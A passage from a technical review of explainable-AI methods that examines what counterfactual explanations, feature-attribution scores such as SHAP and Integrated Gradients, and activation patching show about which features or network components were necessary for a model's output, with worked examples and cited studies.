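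Here y is the output the user wants, yloss is a penalty that shrinks as the model's output approaches y, and λ sets how much closeness to x counts. The program adjusts c step by step to lower the sum. If λ is too large, the input with the lowest sum may be very close to x and leave the output unchanged, so someone still has to check the result by running the model on it.

The choice of distance can determine which of several true explanations the search returns. Mothilal and colleagues give a model with two features between 0 and 1, which outputs yes when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5. On the input (1,1) the total is 0.55, and lowering either x₁ to 0.88 or x₂ to 0.49 changes the output to no. If the distance is the sum of the changes, the nearest counterfactual lowers x₁ alone. If the designer weights changes to x₁ five times as heavily as changes to x₂ in that sum, it lowers x₂ alone. With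 straight-line distance and no weighting, it lowers both, x₁ by about 0.11 and x₂ by about 0.02.

Some tools return several counterfactuals. DiCE, for example, adds a reward for variety to the sum, so that one suggestion might change income and another the length of the loan.

### When the search finds nothing

If one changed input produces a different output, the original output was not necessary over any range that includes that input. Failing to find such an input doesn't prove that the output was necessary, since a better search might have found one.

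In experiments on data from the lender LendingClub, Mothilal and colleagues held one important feature fixed and looked for several different counterfactuals per applicant by changing the others. DiCE found most of them, but Wachter's method, restarted from random points, often failed to, which made the fixed feature look as if it nearly guaranteed the output.

Random sampling can limit how often altered inputs are likely to change the output, but it can't prove that none do. Suppose we draw 300 altered inputs independently from a stated distribution and the output never changes. The flip rate, which is the share of altered inputs from that distribution that change the output, is then below about 1% at 95% confidence. If the rate were 1%, each draw would have a 99% chance of leaving the output unchanged, so the chance of 300 such draws in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. Lowering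 the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 draws.

The bound doesn't rule out rare exceptions. A file with twenty yes-or-no features has about a million possible versions, so at a flip rate of 1%, about 10,000 of them would change the decision. The bound also doesn't cover inputs that the distribution never produces. It requires random draws, so 300 failed attempts by a search program don't establish it.

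Sampling methods can also miss the targets set for them. Watson and colleagues applied Anchors, one of the sampling methods that the verifier checked in the MNIST experiments, to a credit model. They set it to find conditions that preserve the model's output at least 90% of the time, but the conditions it returned for 14 of 100 applications fell below that threshold.

### Grading necessity

If an output is avoidable, it is natural to ask how much each feature contributed to it. Watson and colleagues' program LENS answers this for any subset of features. The user supplies the model, a distribution of altered inputs, a list of candidate factors and an order of preference, such as fewer features before more. LENS then works as follows:

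1. It draws a sample of inputs from the distribution.
2. It takes the candidates in order of preference and calculates how often the output occurs when each is present.
3. It keeps a candidate if this share reaches a threshold, such as 90%, and skips any candidate to which it has already found a preferable alternative.
4. It reports how many of the cases with the output the surviving factors cover between them.

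The last number is Watson and colleagues' share-based measure of necessity, applied to the whole list. Raising the threshold makes each factor more reliable but usually lowers coverage, because fewer factors qualify.

Watson and colleagues tried LENS on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The model wrongly classified "read book forget movie" as positive. LENS used "plate" as a neutral replacement word. Relative to that word, "read", "forget" and "movie" were together a sufficient set, because keeping all three kept the classification positive. Each was also a but-for condition, because replacing any one of them made the classification negative.

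The model correctly classified another review, "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched", as negative. With every other word blanked out, either "choose" or "even" was enough for a negative classification. But blanking out only "paul" in the full review changed the classification to positive, although "choose" and "even" remained. Each word was sufficient only when all the others were blanked out, which is a much weaker claim than sufficiency over all possible reviews.

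LENS considers every subset of the features, so it can't handle long texts or images directly. For a spam filter, Watson and colleagues divided each email into about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line, which gives roughly a thousand subsets. They regard using few parts as an advantage, because people struggle to use explanations with many.

Mothilal and colleagues use counterfactual search to score how necessary or sufficient a feature is for a model's output. To measure necessity, they let the search change only that feature and request between one and eight different counterfactuals for each of 200 cases. The necessity score is the share of requested counterfactuals that the search finds. To measure sufficiency, they fix the feature and let the search change all the others. The sufficiency score is the search's success rate when it can change every feature, minus its success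 rate when that feature is fixed.

The necessity score depends partly on how many values a feature can take. A yes-or-no feature has only one alternative value, so if researchers request eight different counterfactuals, its score cannot exceed 1/8, even if the feature is a but-for condition in every case. LendingClub's loan grade has seven levels, which caps its score at 6/8. Changing the top-ranked feature, usually this grade, almost always changed the output when the researchers requested one counterfactual, but the score fell quickly as they requested more, at least partly because of this limit on alternative values.

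The sufficiency score is strict in another way. In the earlier three-feature model, feature a has a sufficiency of 3/4 on Watson and colleagues' measure, which counts how often the output stays the same when a is held fixed. Mothilal and colleagues' measure tests whether a search can change the output without changing a. On the input (1,1,1), with one counterfactual requested, it gives a score of 0 because the search can find (1,0,0).

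On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Mothilal and colleagues scored the necessity of the three features that two popular attribution methods ranked highest. None scored above 50%, and many scored below 30%. Changing the remaining 17 features together almost always produced a counterfactual, though changing 17 features should be expected to succeed more often than changing one. The result shows that changing the top feature was rarely the only way to change the decision, but that feature could still be the most influential.

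### How the neighbourhood changes the score

All these scores are averages over a set of inputs near the original, called the neighbourhood. In *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*, Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024) consider the neighbouring inputs that have the original output and the original value of a given feature. They define the feature's necessity as the share of these inputs whose output changes when the feature changes.

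For yes-or-no features, this is the probability of necessity, calculated over the neighbourhood. Feature b in the three-feature model scored 1/2 over all eight inputs, but it scores 0 if every input in the neighbourhood has c present and 1 if none does. A necessity score of 0.5 for b therefore depends on both the model and the chosen neighbourhood.

Pawar and colleagues tested how the choice of neighbourhood affects explanation tools, using simple classifiers trained on three medical datasets. They compared each tool's ranking of the features with a ranking by necessity, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. For heart disease, the attribution method SHAP averaged 0.20 when the neighbourhood contained only inputs classified the same way as the patient, and 0.61 when it contained only inputs classified the opposite way. For cervical cancer, the figures were 0.37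 and 0.45. These scores measure agreement between rankings, so a score of 1 would not mean that the top feature was necessary. The differences show that a tool's ranking can change substantially while the model and the patient stay the same.

### Which pixels an image classifier needed

Changing one pixel rarely alters how a classifier labels a photograph, so testing pixels one at a time would usually find nothing necessary. Chockler and Halpern, in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, instead apply Halpern's definition of an actual cause, and treat each pixel as a variable that directly affects the label. On their account, a group of pixels explains a label over a set of images if it meets three conditions:

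- Fixing those pixels produces the label in every image in the set.
- No smaller part of the group would do so.
- Whenever the pixels and the label both occur, at least one of the pixels belongs to an actual cause of the label.

This corrects Mothilal and colleagues' rule, which required some part of the explanation to be a whole cause by itself. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a candidate wins an election if she gets any one of three votes. If A and C vote for her, neither vote alone is a cause of her win, but the two together are. Mothilal and colleagues' rule therefore rejects "A voted for her" as an explanation and accepts only all three votes together. Similarly, a classifier might recognise a cat from its ears and nose, or from its tail and hind paws. Chockler and Halpern accept either group of pixels as an explanation, while Mothilal and colleagues' rule accepts only both groups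 together.

Their version fits ordinary usage better, but it moves further from necessity. The candidate would have won without A's vote, and the classifier would still have labelled the image a cat without the ears. Chockler and Halpern also prove that if pixels do not influence one another and some change to them would alter the label, any smallest sufficient group automatically meets the causal condition. In that setting, calling an explanation "causal" adds nothing to calling it sufficient, and doesn't mean the label depended on the highlighted pixels.

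Chockler and Halpern also consider how to explain a label of "no tumour". Tumours are rare, so most images get this label whatever a given pixel shows, and almost any pixel can appear to explain it. They recommend calculating the scores over scans of patients whom doctors suspected of having a tumour, and requiring scores very close to 1. The explanation would then have to cover all the likely tumour sites. Another option is a grid of dark patches spaced too closely for the smallest tumour to fit between them. They had not yet built a program that does this.

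*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines three kinds of explanation for an image classifier's label. A sufficient explanation is a minimal group of pixels that keeps the label when everything else is blacked out. A necessary explanation is a minimal group whose removal changes the label. A complete explanation is a group that meets both conditions. Their program ranks the pixels by estimated influence, then adds them in that order to a black image while deleting them from the original. It continues until the classifier gives the label to the first image and no longer gives it to the second.

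One of their examples is a photograph that a standard classifier labels "washbasin":

| Pixels shown to the classifier | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The whole photograph | washbasin | 0.60 |
| Sufficient explanation only | washbasin | 0.04 |
| Complete explanation only | washbasin | 0.757 |
| Everything except the complete explanation | toilet seat | not given |
| 82% of the photograph | washbasin | 0.60 |

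With only the sufficient pixels, "washbasin" is still the top label, but its confidence is 0.04, barely ahead of the alternatives. Reproducing the original confidence took 82% of the image. The complete explanation gives a higher confidence than the whole photograph, so some of the remaining pixels must lower the confidence. The sufficient pixels were therefore enough to keep the label, but the rest of the image still affected the output.

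On average, sufficient explanations covered about 4% of the image, while matching the original confidence required about 53%. The program is also fast, taking around six seconds per image on one common network.

Kelly and Chockler prove that sufficient explanations over every possible image are the same as the abductive explanations that verifiers produce. Their program cannot check every possible image, however. In one example, a small group of pixels was enough for the label "ladybug" against a black background, but revealing at most 20 more pixels of the same photograph changed the label to a young newt. A verifier that allowed partly covered photographs would have rejected that group. Claims of necessity also depend on the use of black to cover the removed pixels. The classifier labels a washbasin scene with a black hole in it "toilet seat", but it might give a different label if the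 hole were filled with tiles.

### Building necessity into the explanation

Signals recorded over time, such as heart traces, have a similar problem with redundancy. *Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that detects heart attacks from a raised segment in some leads of the trace. A matching dip in the opposite leads usually accompanies it. Either pattern alone may preserve the diagnosis, so a tool that looks for sufficient segments could highlight either one. If the model relies mainly on the raised segment, only removing that segment changes the diagnosis.

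TimePNS first learns to select a small part of the recording that preserves the classifier's output. It also learns a simplified causal model of the hidden factors behind the signals. It then alters one hidden factor at one moment, works out the effects on later moments, converts the result back into a recording and runs the classifier on it. The more the classifier's confidence drops, the more necessary TimePNS rates that factor, and it adjusts the selection accordingly.

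In an example from epilepsy data, TimePNS and two earlier methods, TimeX and its successor TimeX++, each selected half of the recording, and each selected half was enough to preserve the output. Removing the selected half lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.001 for TimeX, 0.514 for TimeX++ and 0.740 for TimePNS. The TimeX result is a clear case of overdetermination, because the half left after the removal was also enough to preserve the output.

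On three artificial datasets with known important segments, TimePNS scored highest on a combined measure of precision and recall, with 0.75, 0.92 and 0.86 against 0.69, 0.90 and 0.83 for the best alternative. This was mostly because it selected fewer irrelevant segments. On each dataset at least one other method recovered more of the true segments, and on one of them the best rival's recall was 0.90 against TimePNS's 0.80. An explanation that aims for necessity may therefore omit things that mattered. The necessity estimates also depend on the learned causal model. If that model is wrong about how one moment affects the next, the altered recordings don't represent what would have happened.

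### Five kinds of counterfactual

"Counterfactual explanation" covers several different claims, which Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, sort out by listing nine properties that an explanation method might have and proving which combinations are possible. Their running example is a model that chooses an outing for a friend. It picks the beach whenever the weather is hot. It picks the mountains if the weather is mild and she likes climbing, or if it is freezing and she likes skiing. Otherwise it picks the cinema. The properties lead to five kinds of explanation:

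| Kind | What it lists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Values that every case with this output has | Hot, for the beach |
| Local necessary reason | Values in this case that cannot change, by themselves, without changing the output | Mild, for a climber sent to the mountains on a mild day |
| Global sufficient reason | Values that no case with this output has | Freezing and climbing, against the mountains |
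| Sceptical sufficient reason | New values that would rule out this output whatever the other features were | Hot, against the mountains for the same climber |
| Credulous sufficient reason | New values that would change the output in this case | Skiing, for a reader sent to the cinema on a freezing day |

A necessary reason in this sense is stricter than a but-for condition, because Amgoud and Cooper require every possible replacement to change the output. For the reader on the freezing day, replacing "reading" with "skiing" changes the output from the cinema to the mountains, but replacing it with "climbing" doesn't change the output. Her love of reading is therefore a but-for condition relative to skiing but not to climbing, and it isn't a necessary reason. A yes-or-no feature has only one possible replacement, so the two ideas coincide.

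One of their impossibility results is that no method can always return an explanation, draw it from the actual features of the case, and guarantee that changing those features changes the output. For example, the reader could still go to the cinema if the weather, her hobby or both changed, so no necessary reason exists for her trip. A tool that always names a necessary reason must therefore sometimes be using "necessary" in a weaker sense.

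Almost all existing tools, including those that follow Wachter's approach, produce credulous sufficient reasons. These are the weakest of the five kinds, but one always exists unless the user rules out changes to features such as age. Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons suit people better when they exist, because a single one covers every possible replacement. They base this on earlier findings that people prefer short explanations and did not test it on users.

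### Whether a counterfactual explains the output

A true counterfactual can still give someone little understanding of why the model gave its output. On a common view in philosophy, understanding why something happened requires true beliefs about its causes. Knowing one cause gives partial understanding, but someone deciding whether to contest a decision may need to know all of them.

Suppose that in the two-feature model, "yes" means that the bank refuses the loan, and x₂ is the share of ethnic minority residents in the applicant's neighbourhood. If the distance is the sum of the changes, the nearest counterfactual changes only x₁. This correctly identifies x₁ as a cause of the refusal, because lowering it would have led to an approval. But the applicant would also have got the loan if she had lived in a neighbourhood where x₂ was below 0.5. The explanation omits this second cause, which,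 unlike the first, would have given her grounds to complain.

Asking for more counterfactuals helps, but how often a feature appears in them is a poor guide to its importance. In 98% of test cases on the German credit data, DiCE changed the number of existing credits the applicant had at the bank and the number of dependants more than any other features. One of the attribution methods ranked these features 13th and 18th out of 20. DiCE rewards variety, which may explain some of the difference.

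The best reply is that the same method can find the missing causes. A counterfactual shows what happens when someone changes the model's input, which is the right kind of evidence for a causal claim, and anyone who can run the model can test more changes. If the input has twenty yes-or-no features, changing each one in turn takes twenty more runs and finds every feature that is a but-for condition on its own. Finding overdetermined causes takes more work, since checking every combination would take about a million runs.

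An applicant who already suspects a particular feature needs to test far fewer changed inputs. She can change only her neighbourhood and, if the output stays the same, change it again with her income or credit history set to other values. This requires access to the model, which a bank does not give her by sending one nearest counterfactual.

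## What feature-attribution scores say about necessity

Some of the most widely used explanation tools report a score for each feature instead of a changed input. Such a tool might report that Maria's income contributed −0.4 to the output and her recent default −0.3. These scores don't establish that the model would have approved her with a higher income, though she could easily read them that way.

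### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP, the best-known attribution method, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. The features are the players. For a set of features S, let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the others take values from a baseline, which can be one fixed input or a collection of background data. With n features in a set N, the score of feature i is

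$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$

A simpler procedure gives the same number. It starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, records how much the output changes when feature i switches, and averages that change over every possible order.

For the three-feature model on the input (1,1,1), with an all-zero baseline and yes counted as 1 and no as 0, there are six orders:

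| Order of switching | Output after each switch | Feature that turns no into yes |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | no, yes, yes | b |
| a, c, b | no, yes, yes | c |
| b, a, c | no, yes, yes | a |
| b, c, a | no, no, yes | a |
| c, a, b | no, yes, yes | a |
| c, b, a | no, no, yes | a |

Feature a therefore scores 2/3, and b and c score 1/6 each. Neither b nor c is a but-for condition, but both receive credit because each would matter if the other were absent. This is a reasonable way to treat overdetermination, but it means a positive score doesn't show that the output would have been different without the feature.

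The scores also depend on the baseline. If the background data are all eight possible inputs, equally weighted, the scores are 11/24 for a and 1/12 each for b and c, even though the model and the input haven't changed.

Calculating exact scores requires a value for every subset of features, so tools usually estimate the scores. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the general-purpose estimator KernelSHAP matches the exact Shapley values only in the limit of infinite samples, while TreeSHAP keeps all their properties for models built from decision trees. The points below also apply to exact scores.

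### Integrated Gradients, completeness and linearity

Integrated Gradients is for models whose output has a slope with respect to each feature, such as neural networks. It moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and adds up the slopes along the way:

$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$

A yes-or-no output has no useful slope, so people apply the method to the number the decision is based on. In the three-feature model that number is 0.4a + 0.1b + 0.1c, and the scores of a, b and c for the input (1,1,1) with an all-zero baseline are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1.

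Both methods are linear, which means that if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. They are also complete, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output (or average output) for the baseline. Completeness establishes only how the output would change if every feature moved to the baseline at once.

A model with one feature shows how much this leaves open. Let f(x) = x² − x, with the input at 1 and the baseline at 0. The slope is 2x − 1, which runs from −1 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the two halves of the path cancel:

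$IG = (1-0)\int_0^1 (2t - 1)\,dt = 0$

The score is zero, but the slope at the input is 1, so a small increase in the feature raises the output and a small decrease lowers it. The model x − x² also scores zero, but its output moves in the opposite direction. A model that always outputs 0 scores zero as well. A zero score therefore doesn't show whether changing the feature would change the output, or in which direction.

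SHAP also gives zero in all three cases, because with only one feature, completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0). Agreement between the methods is therefore weak evidence that either is right. *An interpretable TimeMIL framework for fNIRS* applies Integrated Gradients and a relative of SHAP to a classifier that uses brain signals to tell schizophrenia from bipolar disorder, and treats agreement between the two methods as grounds for more confidence. Their agreement may reduce worries about estimation errors, but it doesn't address a weakness that both methods share.

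### Equal scores, different necessity

Yes-or-no models have the same problem. Suppose three models take the same three features as input. The first outputs yes if at least one feature is present, the second if at least two are, and the third only if all three are. On the input (1,1,1), with an all-zero baseline, every feature scores 1/3 in every model, because the features are interchangeable and the scores must add up to 1. Each feature is a but-for condition in the third model, but no feature is in the other two, and in the first each feature is sufficient alone. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell which model produced them.

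Integrated Gradients has a similar limitation because its scores don't depend on the decision threshold. If the three-feature model needed a total of 0.55 instead of 0.5 for a yes, the scores would still be 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, but removing either b or c would now change the output to no.

A score can even be zero for the only feature that was necessary. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a model with two yes-or-no features that outputs 1 whenever the first is present. If the first is absent, the output is 3/2 with the second feature present and −1/2 without it. On the input (1,1) the output is 1. Changing the second feature does nothing, while changing the first raises the output to 3/2. With all four inputs equally likely as background data, SHAP scores the first feature as follows:

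1. If it switches first, the average output goes from 3/4 to 1, a change of +1/4.
2. If it switches second, the average output goes from 5/4 to 1, a change of −1/4.
3. The average of the two is 0.

The second feature's score of 1/4 comes entirely from the order in which its value is revealed before the first feature's. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that a feature that appears in no abductive explanation can have the largest score. Létoffé and colleagues describe similar failures in models whose output changes continuously.

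Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but replacing the average output with a value v(S) that is 1 if S is a sufficient set and 0 if not. A feature then scores zero exactly when it belongs to no abductive explanation. Their tool, nuSHAP, estimates these scores from a sample of inputs. They compared its five top-ranked features with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top ranks. The average overlap was below 0.5 on eight datasets and 0 on MNIST. But it reached 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, so their summary that there is "essentially no correlation" is too sweeping.

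The corrected scores better indicate which features can matter, but they still don't identify the necessary ones. For the three-feature model, the scores are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, because the sufficient sets for (1,1,1) are exactly the sets that gave a yes from the all-zero baseline. For the models that need one, two or three features, each feature still scores 1/3.

### A theorem about guessing from scores

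Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for a large class of questions, no way of reading the scores avoids these cases.

Using feature-attribution scores to infer a model's behaviour can be treated as a hypothesis test. A person looks at the scores and answers yes or no, possibly with some randomness, to whether the model has a certain behaviour near an input, such as whether its output changes when income varies by up to 5,000. Sensitivity is the probability that the person answers yes when the behaviour is present, and specificity is the probability that they answer no when it is absent. Both are taken in the worst case over all the models that might have produced the scores. A person who ignores the scores and answers yes with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1.

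According to the theorem, if two assumptions hold, the sensitivity and specificity of any test that uses only the scores of a complete and linear method can't add up to more than 1, so the test isn't guaranteed to beat random guessing. The first assumption is that the possible models are varied enough that behaviour near the input doesn't limit behaviour further away. Functions made of straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent, meet this assumption. The second is that the baseline lies at least partly outside the region the question covers.

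The idea of the proof is to change the scores without changing the behaviour in question:

1. Take any model and add a term that depends only on feature i. Let the term be zero throughout the region around the input and equal to some number k at the baseline.
2. Inside the region, the new model behaves exactly like the old one.
3. By linearity, its scores are the old scores plus the scores of the added term. The term ignores the other features, so they get nothing from it, and by completeness feature i gets the whole difference, 0 − k.
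4. Since k can be any number, feature i can have any score. Doing the same for the other features makes the scores of one model match those of another that behaves differently near the input.

If two models have identical feature-attribution scores, a test based only on those scores returns yes with the same probability p for both. If one model has the behaviour and the other lacks it, the test's sensitivity is at most p and its specificity is at most 1 − p. The functions x² − x and 0 are an example of such a pair.

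This happens because the score compares the input with a baseline that may be far away, while the question concerns small changes to the input. One response, proposed in *VARSHAP* (2025), is to base the score on the variance of the output near the input, so that the model's behaviour on distant inputs can't affect it. The user then has to choose the size of the neighbourhood around the input, and this choice affects the answer as much as it did for graded necessity scores.

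### Scores against direct queries

A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out scores working well on the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested common attribution methods on trained neural networks. They used the scores to predict which way to change a feature to improve the output, and whether the output depended on a feature at all within a region. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than random guessing.

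They propose stating the question precisely and then testing it directly on the model. For a question about income within 5,000 of its actual value, that means running the model on many inputs in that range and looking at the outputs. They find that this simple approach can outperform more elaborate attribution methods. Its answers have the usual limits of sampling, but more runs make them more reliable, whereas more computing time for a SHAP score only brings it closer to the exact Shapley value.

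Trying each value in turn settles a but-for claim about a feature with few possible values. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, explain how the same approach works for numerical features in a decision tree. The tree only compares such a feature with a few thresholds, so it is enough to try one value from each interval the thresholds create. In their example, a tree recommends a 90-minute film from 2005 with a rating of 0.85, and the only necessary feature is the length. Length combined with either the rating or the year is enough for the recommendation, so neither of those two is necessary. For a decision tree, their algorithm finds every necessary feature in time proportional to the size of the tree plus the number of features.

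### Do high-scoring features form a necessary set?

Scores might still be useful in groups. A doctor looking at a heat map of a brain scan sees a highlighted region, not a ranking of single pixels, and might assume that the region as a whole was necessary for the classifier's output. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025) tested this assumption in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*.

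They write $f_S(x)$ for the average output when the features in S keep their values and the rest come from a reference distribution, and $f_\emptyset(x)$ for the average when nothing is kept. With $\bar{S}$ for the features outside S, their definitions are:

$S \text{ is } \varepsilon\text{-sufficient if } |f(x) - f_S(x)| \leq \varepsilon$

$S \text{ is } \varepsilon\text{-necessary if } |f_{\bar{S}}(x) - f_\emptyset(x)| \leq \varepsilon$

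A set of features is sufficient if keeping only that set leaves the output close to its original value, and necessary if removing it returns the output to roughly what the model gives when given no information about the case. In the three-feature model, with an all-zero reference and ε = 0, {a} and {b,c} are each necessary for the yes on (1,1,1). The full set of features always meets both definitions, so an explanation is informative only if it is small.

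The first image test used a classifier that detects bleeding in brain scans. For 20 scans that the classifier marked positive, Bharti and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and two other existing methods. They rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1, kept the pixels above a threshold, and replaced the removed pixels with their average values in the training images. At thresholds below 0.1, many of the methods found sufficient sets, but none found necessary sets at any threshold. Only programs that Bharti and colleagues had built to search for necessity found necessary sets.

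In a second test, on 100 photographs that a classifier had correctly labelled as smiling, many existing methods again found sufficient sets, but none found necessary ones. Twenty scans and 100 faces are small samples, and both classifiers have the same architecture. Still, the result fits how the methods work, because nothing in the score calculation requires that removing the highlighted pixels also removes the evidence for the model's output.

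The sufficient and necessary sets contain different features when the input contains the same evidence more than once. In scans with several bleeds, the sufficient set covered one or two of them but never all, because one was enough to keep the output. The necessary set covered at least part of every bleed. On the faces, the sufficient set was the mouth. When an image generator redrew the mouth to fit the rest of the face, it drew another smile, because the eyes and dimples still suggested one. The necessary set included the eyes and dimples as well as the mouth.

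Bharti and colleagues prove that a small sufficient set and a small necessary set must share at least one feature if either set keeps its property when features are added and ε is less than half the gap between $f(x)$ and $f_\emptyset(x)$. They also tested models that each used ten features, including one that predicted whether Californians earned more than $50,000. When they limited explanations to three features, the features chosen changed steadily as they put more weight on sufficiency and less on necessity.

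They also use "necessary" in a weaker sense than usual. In one scan, removing all the bleeding regions lowered the output to about 0.64, the classifier's output for the average training image. If the hospital treats anything above 0.5 as positive, the scan would still be positive, so even this set would not be a but-for condition of the diagnosis. With the faces, redrawing the "necessary" set removed the smile in only half of the new images.

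### Where scores can still help

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because their behaviour far from an input determines their behaviour near it. The three-feature model's total is linear, so its Integrated Gradients scores of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 show how much the total falls when each feature is removed. Anyone who also knows the total of 0.6 and the threshold of 0.5 can work out every counterfactual.

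It also doesn't apply to infinitesimal changes. The plain gradient, which is not a complete method, gives the exact slope at the input. For x² − x, it would give 1, where Integrated Gradients gives 0. However, the slope at Maria's current income doesn't show what the model would do if she earned 15,000 more.

Extra knowledge about a model can make a score informative too. Suppose a bank has built its model so that a higher income never lowers an applicant's rating. The slopes for income then can't cancel, so an Integrated Gradients score of zero for income means that income had no effect anywhere on the line between the baseline and the applicant. The theorem's first assumption fails here because the bank has ruled out the models that would produce a misleading zero.

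Finally, a method with no guarantee may still usually be right on a particular kind of model, and the only way to find out is to check its scores against direct queries. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) checked this for models that assess drilling prospects. In some cases, the features that SHAP and another popular method, LIME, ranked highest were not the most necessary or the most sufficient. A bank could still use SHAP to decide which of Maria's features to test first. A misleading score would then add only a few extra runs, as long as the bank also tested the low-scoring features.

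## Removing or replacing parts inside the network

The methods described so far change a model's input. Someone who has the weights can also change its internal computation by stopping the model partway through an input, overwriting some of the numbers it has computed and letting it finish. If the output changes, the overwritten part made a difference. The result depends on the replacement values and on how the rest of the network responds, even though this looks like the most direct way to test whether an internal part was necessary.

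### Overwriting a part and running the rest

Most of this work concerns large language models, which are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and a block of neurons. The attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. Heads and neurons add their results to a running total that later layers use as input. After the last layer, the model turns this total into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The margin between two tokens is the difference between their logits.

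Ablation removes a part's contribution by overwriting its activation with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on some other input. Activation patching is a more controlled version, in which the replacement comes from an input that differs in one chosen respect. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses the example of a sentence that begins "The manager", where the next word should be "is" rather than "are". The test has four steps:

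1. Run the model on "The managers" and store the activation of the part under test.
2. Run the model on "The manager" and record the margin of "is" over "are".
3. Run "The manager" again, but overwrite the part's activation with the stored one and let the later layers recalculate.
4. Compare the two margins.

If "are" now has the higher logit, the part was a but-for condition of the model's preference for "is". This means that the model would not have preferred "is" if the part had had the value it has for "The managers", with everything before it unchanged and everything after it recalculated.

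### Corrupting a part or restoring it

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes patching in one direction as a test of necessity and in the other as a test of sufficiency. To test necessity, researchers take a run that gives the right answer and replace one part's activation with its value from a corrupted input, one that lacks the information the task needs. To test sufficiency, they run the model on the corrupted input and restore the same part's activation to its value from the working run.

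Each test misses some causes. Suppose the output depends on two parts, A and B, which are both on in the working run and both off in the corrupted one.

| Output is yes when | Corrupt A in the working run | Restore A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| A or B is on | Stays yes, so the test misses A | Becomes yes, so the test finds A |
| A and B are both on | Becomes no, so the test finds A | Stays no, so the test misses A |

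Both results are accurate, because A isn't a but-for condition when either part is enough, and it isn't sufficient when both are needed. But neither result alone shows that A played no role. Restoring a part is also a weak test of sufficiency, because it uses only one set of values for the other parts, taken from a single corrupted run.

The "or" case is overdetermination, and Mueller expects it to be common in networks. A layer has many neurons, and some are likely to push a later neuron in the same direction. If two together push the later neuron close to its maximum, removing either one hardly changes it, and a search that removes one part at a time will miss both. Mueller recommends testing in both directions, since testing every combination is impossible. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers often use for this work, has 144 attention heads, and the number of possible subsets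 of those heads has 44 digits.

In 2024, however, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of several parts of a large language model being fully redundant at the same time. The effects of different parts usually add up, so removing one still measurably lowers the margin.

Another problem is that necessity doesn't always carry through a chain of parts. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. In the same way, a head can be necessary for a neuron's activation, and that activation necessary for the output, even though removing the head leaves the output unchanged. A diagram with arrows from the head to the neuron and from the neuron to the output therefore doesn't show that the output depended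 on the head.

### Heads that take over when others fail

GPT-2 small provides a well-known example of preemption. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model favours "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the parts behind this behaviour and found three attention heads that write the correct name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the correct name's margin over the other name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing these eight backups as well causes 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Other researchers have found similar compensation elsewhere and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

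A search that removes one head at a time can miss both groups, because the backups cover for the main heads and do little themselves while the main heads are working. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head on every measurement of it in the intact model. Their method therefore measures each head twice:

1. Remove the head from the intact model and measure how much the output probabilities change.
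2. Remove the main heads, then remove the same head as well, and measure the further change.
3. Subtract the first change from the second, and rank the heads by the result.

Gong and colleagues scored each ranking by its AUC, the chance that it places a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing scores 0.5. Removing heads one at a time from the intact model scored 0.60, the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67, and the new method scored 0.94. When they instead removed sets of three other heads, which damaged the model by a similar amount, the score fell to about 0.40. The result therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

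An older measure, close to the one that first identified these backups, scores slightly higher at 0.97, but it requires knowing in advance which two names are competing. The new method works only if someone has already found the main heads. Its ranking is also less accurate than 0.94 suggests. Only 8 of the 141 candidates are backups, so even a few non-backups ranked near the top matter. The method's average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the list, is 0.56.

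Gong and colleagues also removed the main heads while freezing the original activations of the backup heads their method had selected, so that the backups couldn't compensate. The margin then fell sharply, which shows that the main heads mattered with the backups held at their actual values. This is a graded form of Halpern's test for preemption. An ordinary ablation instead measures what the model would have done without the main heads, because it lets the backups respond.

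### Repair that was there all along

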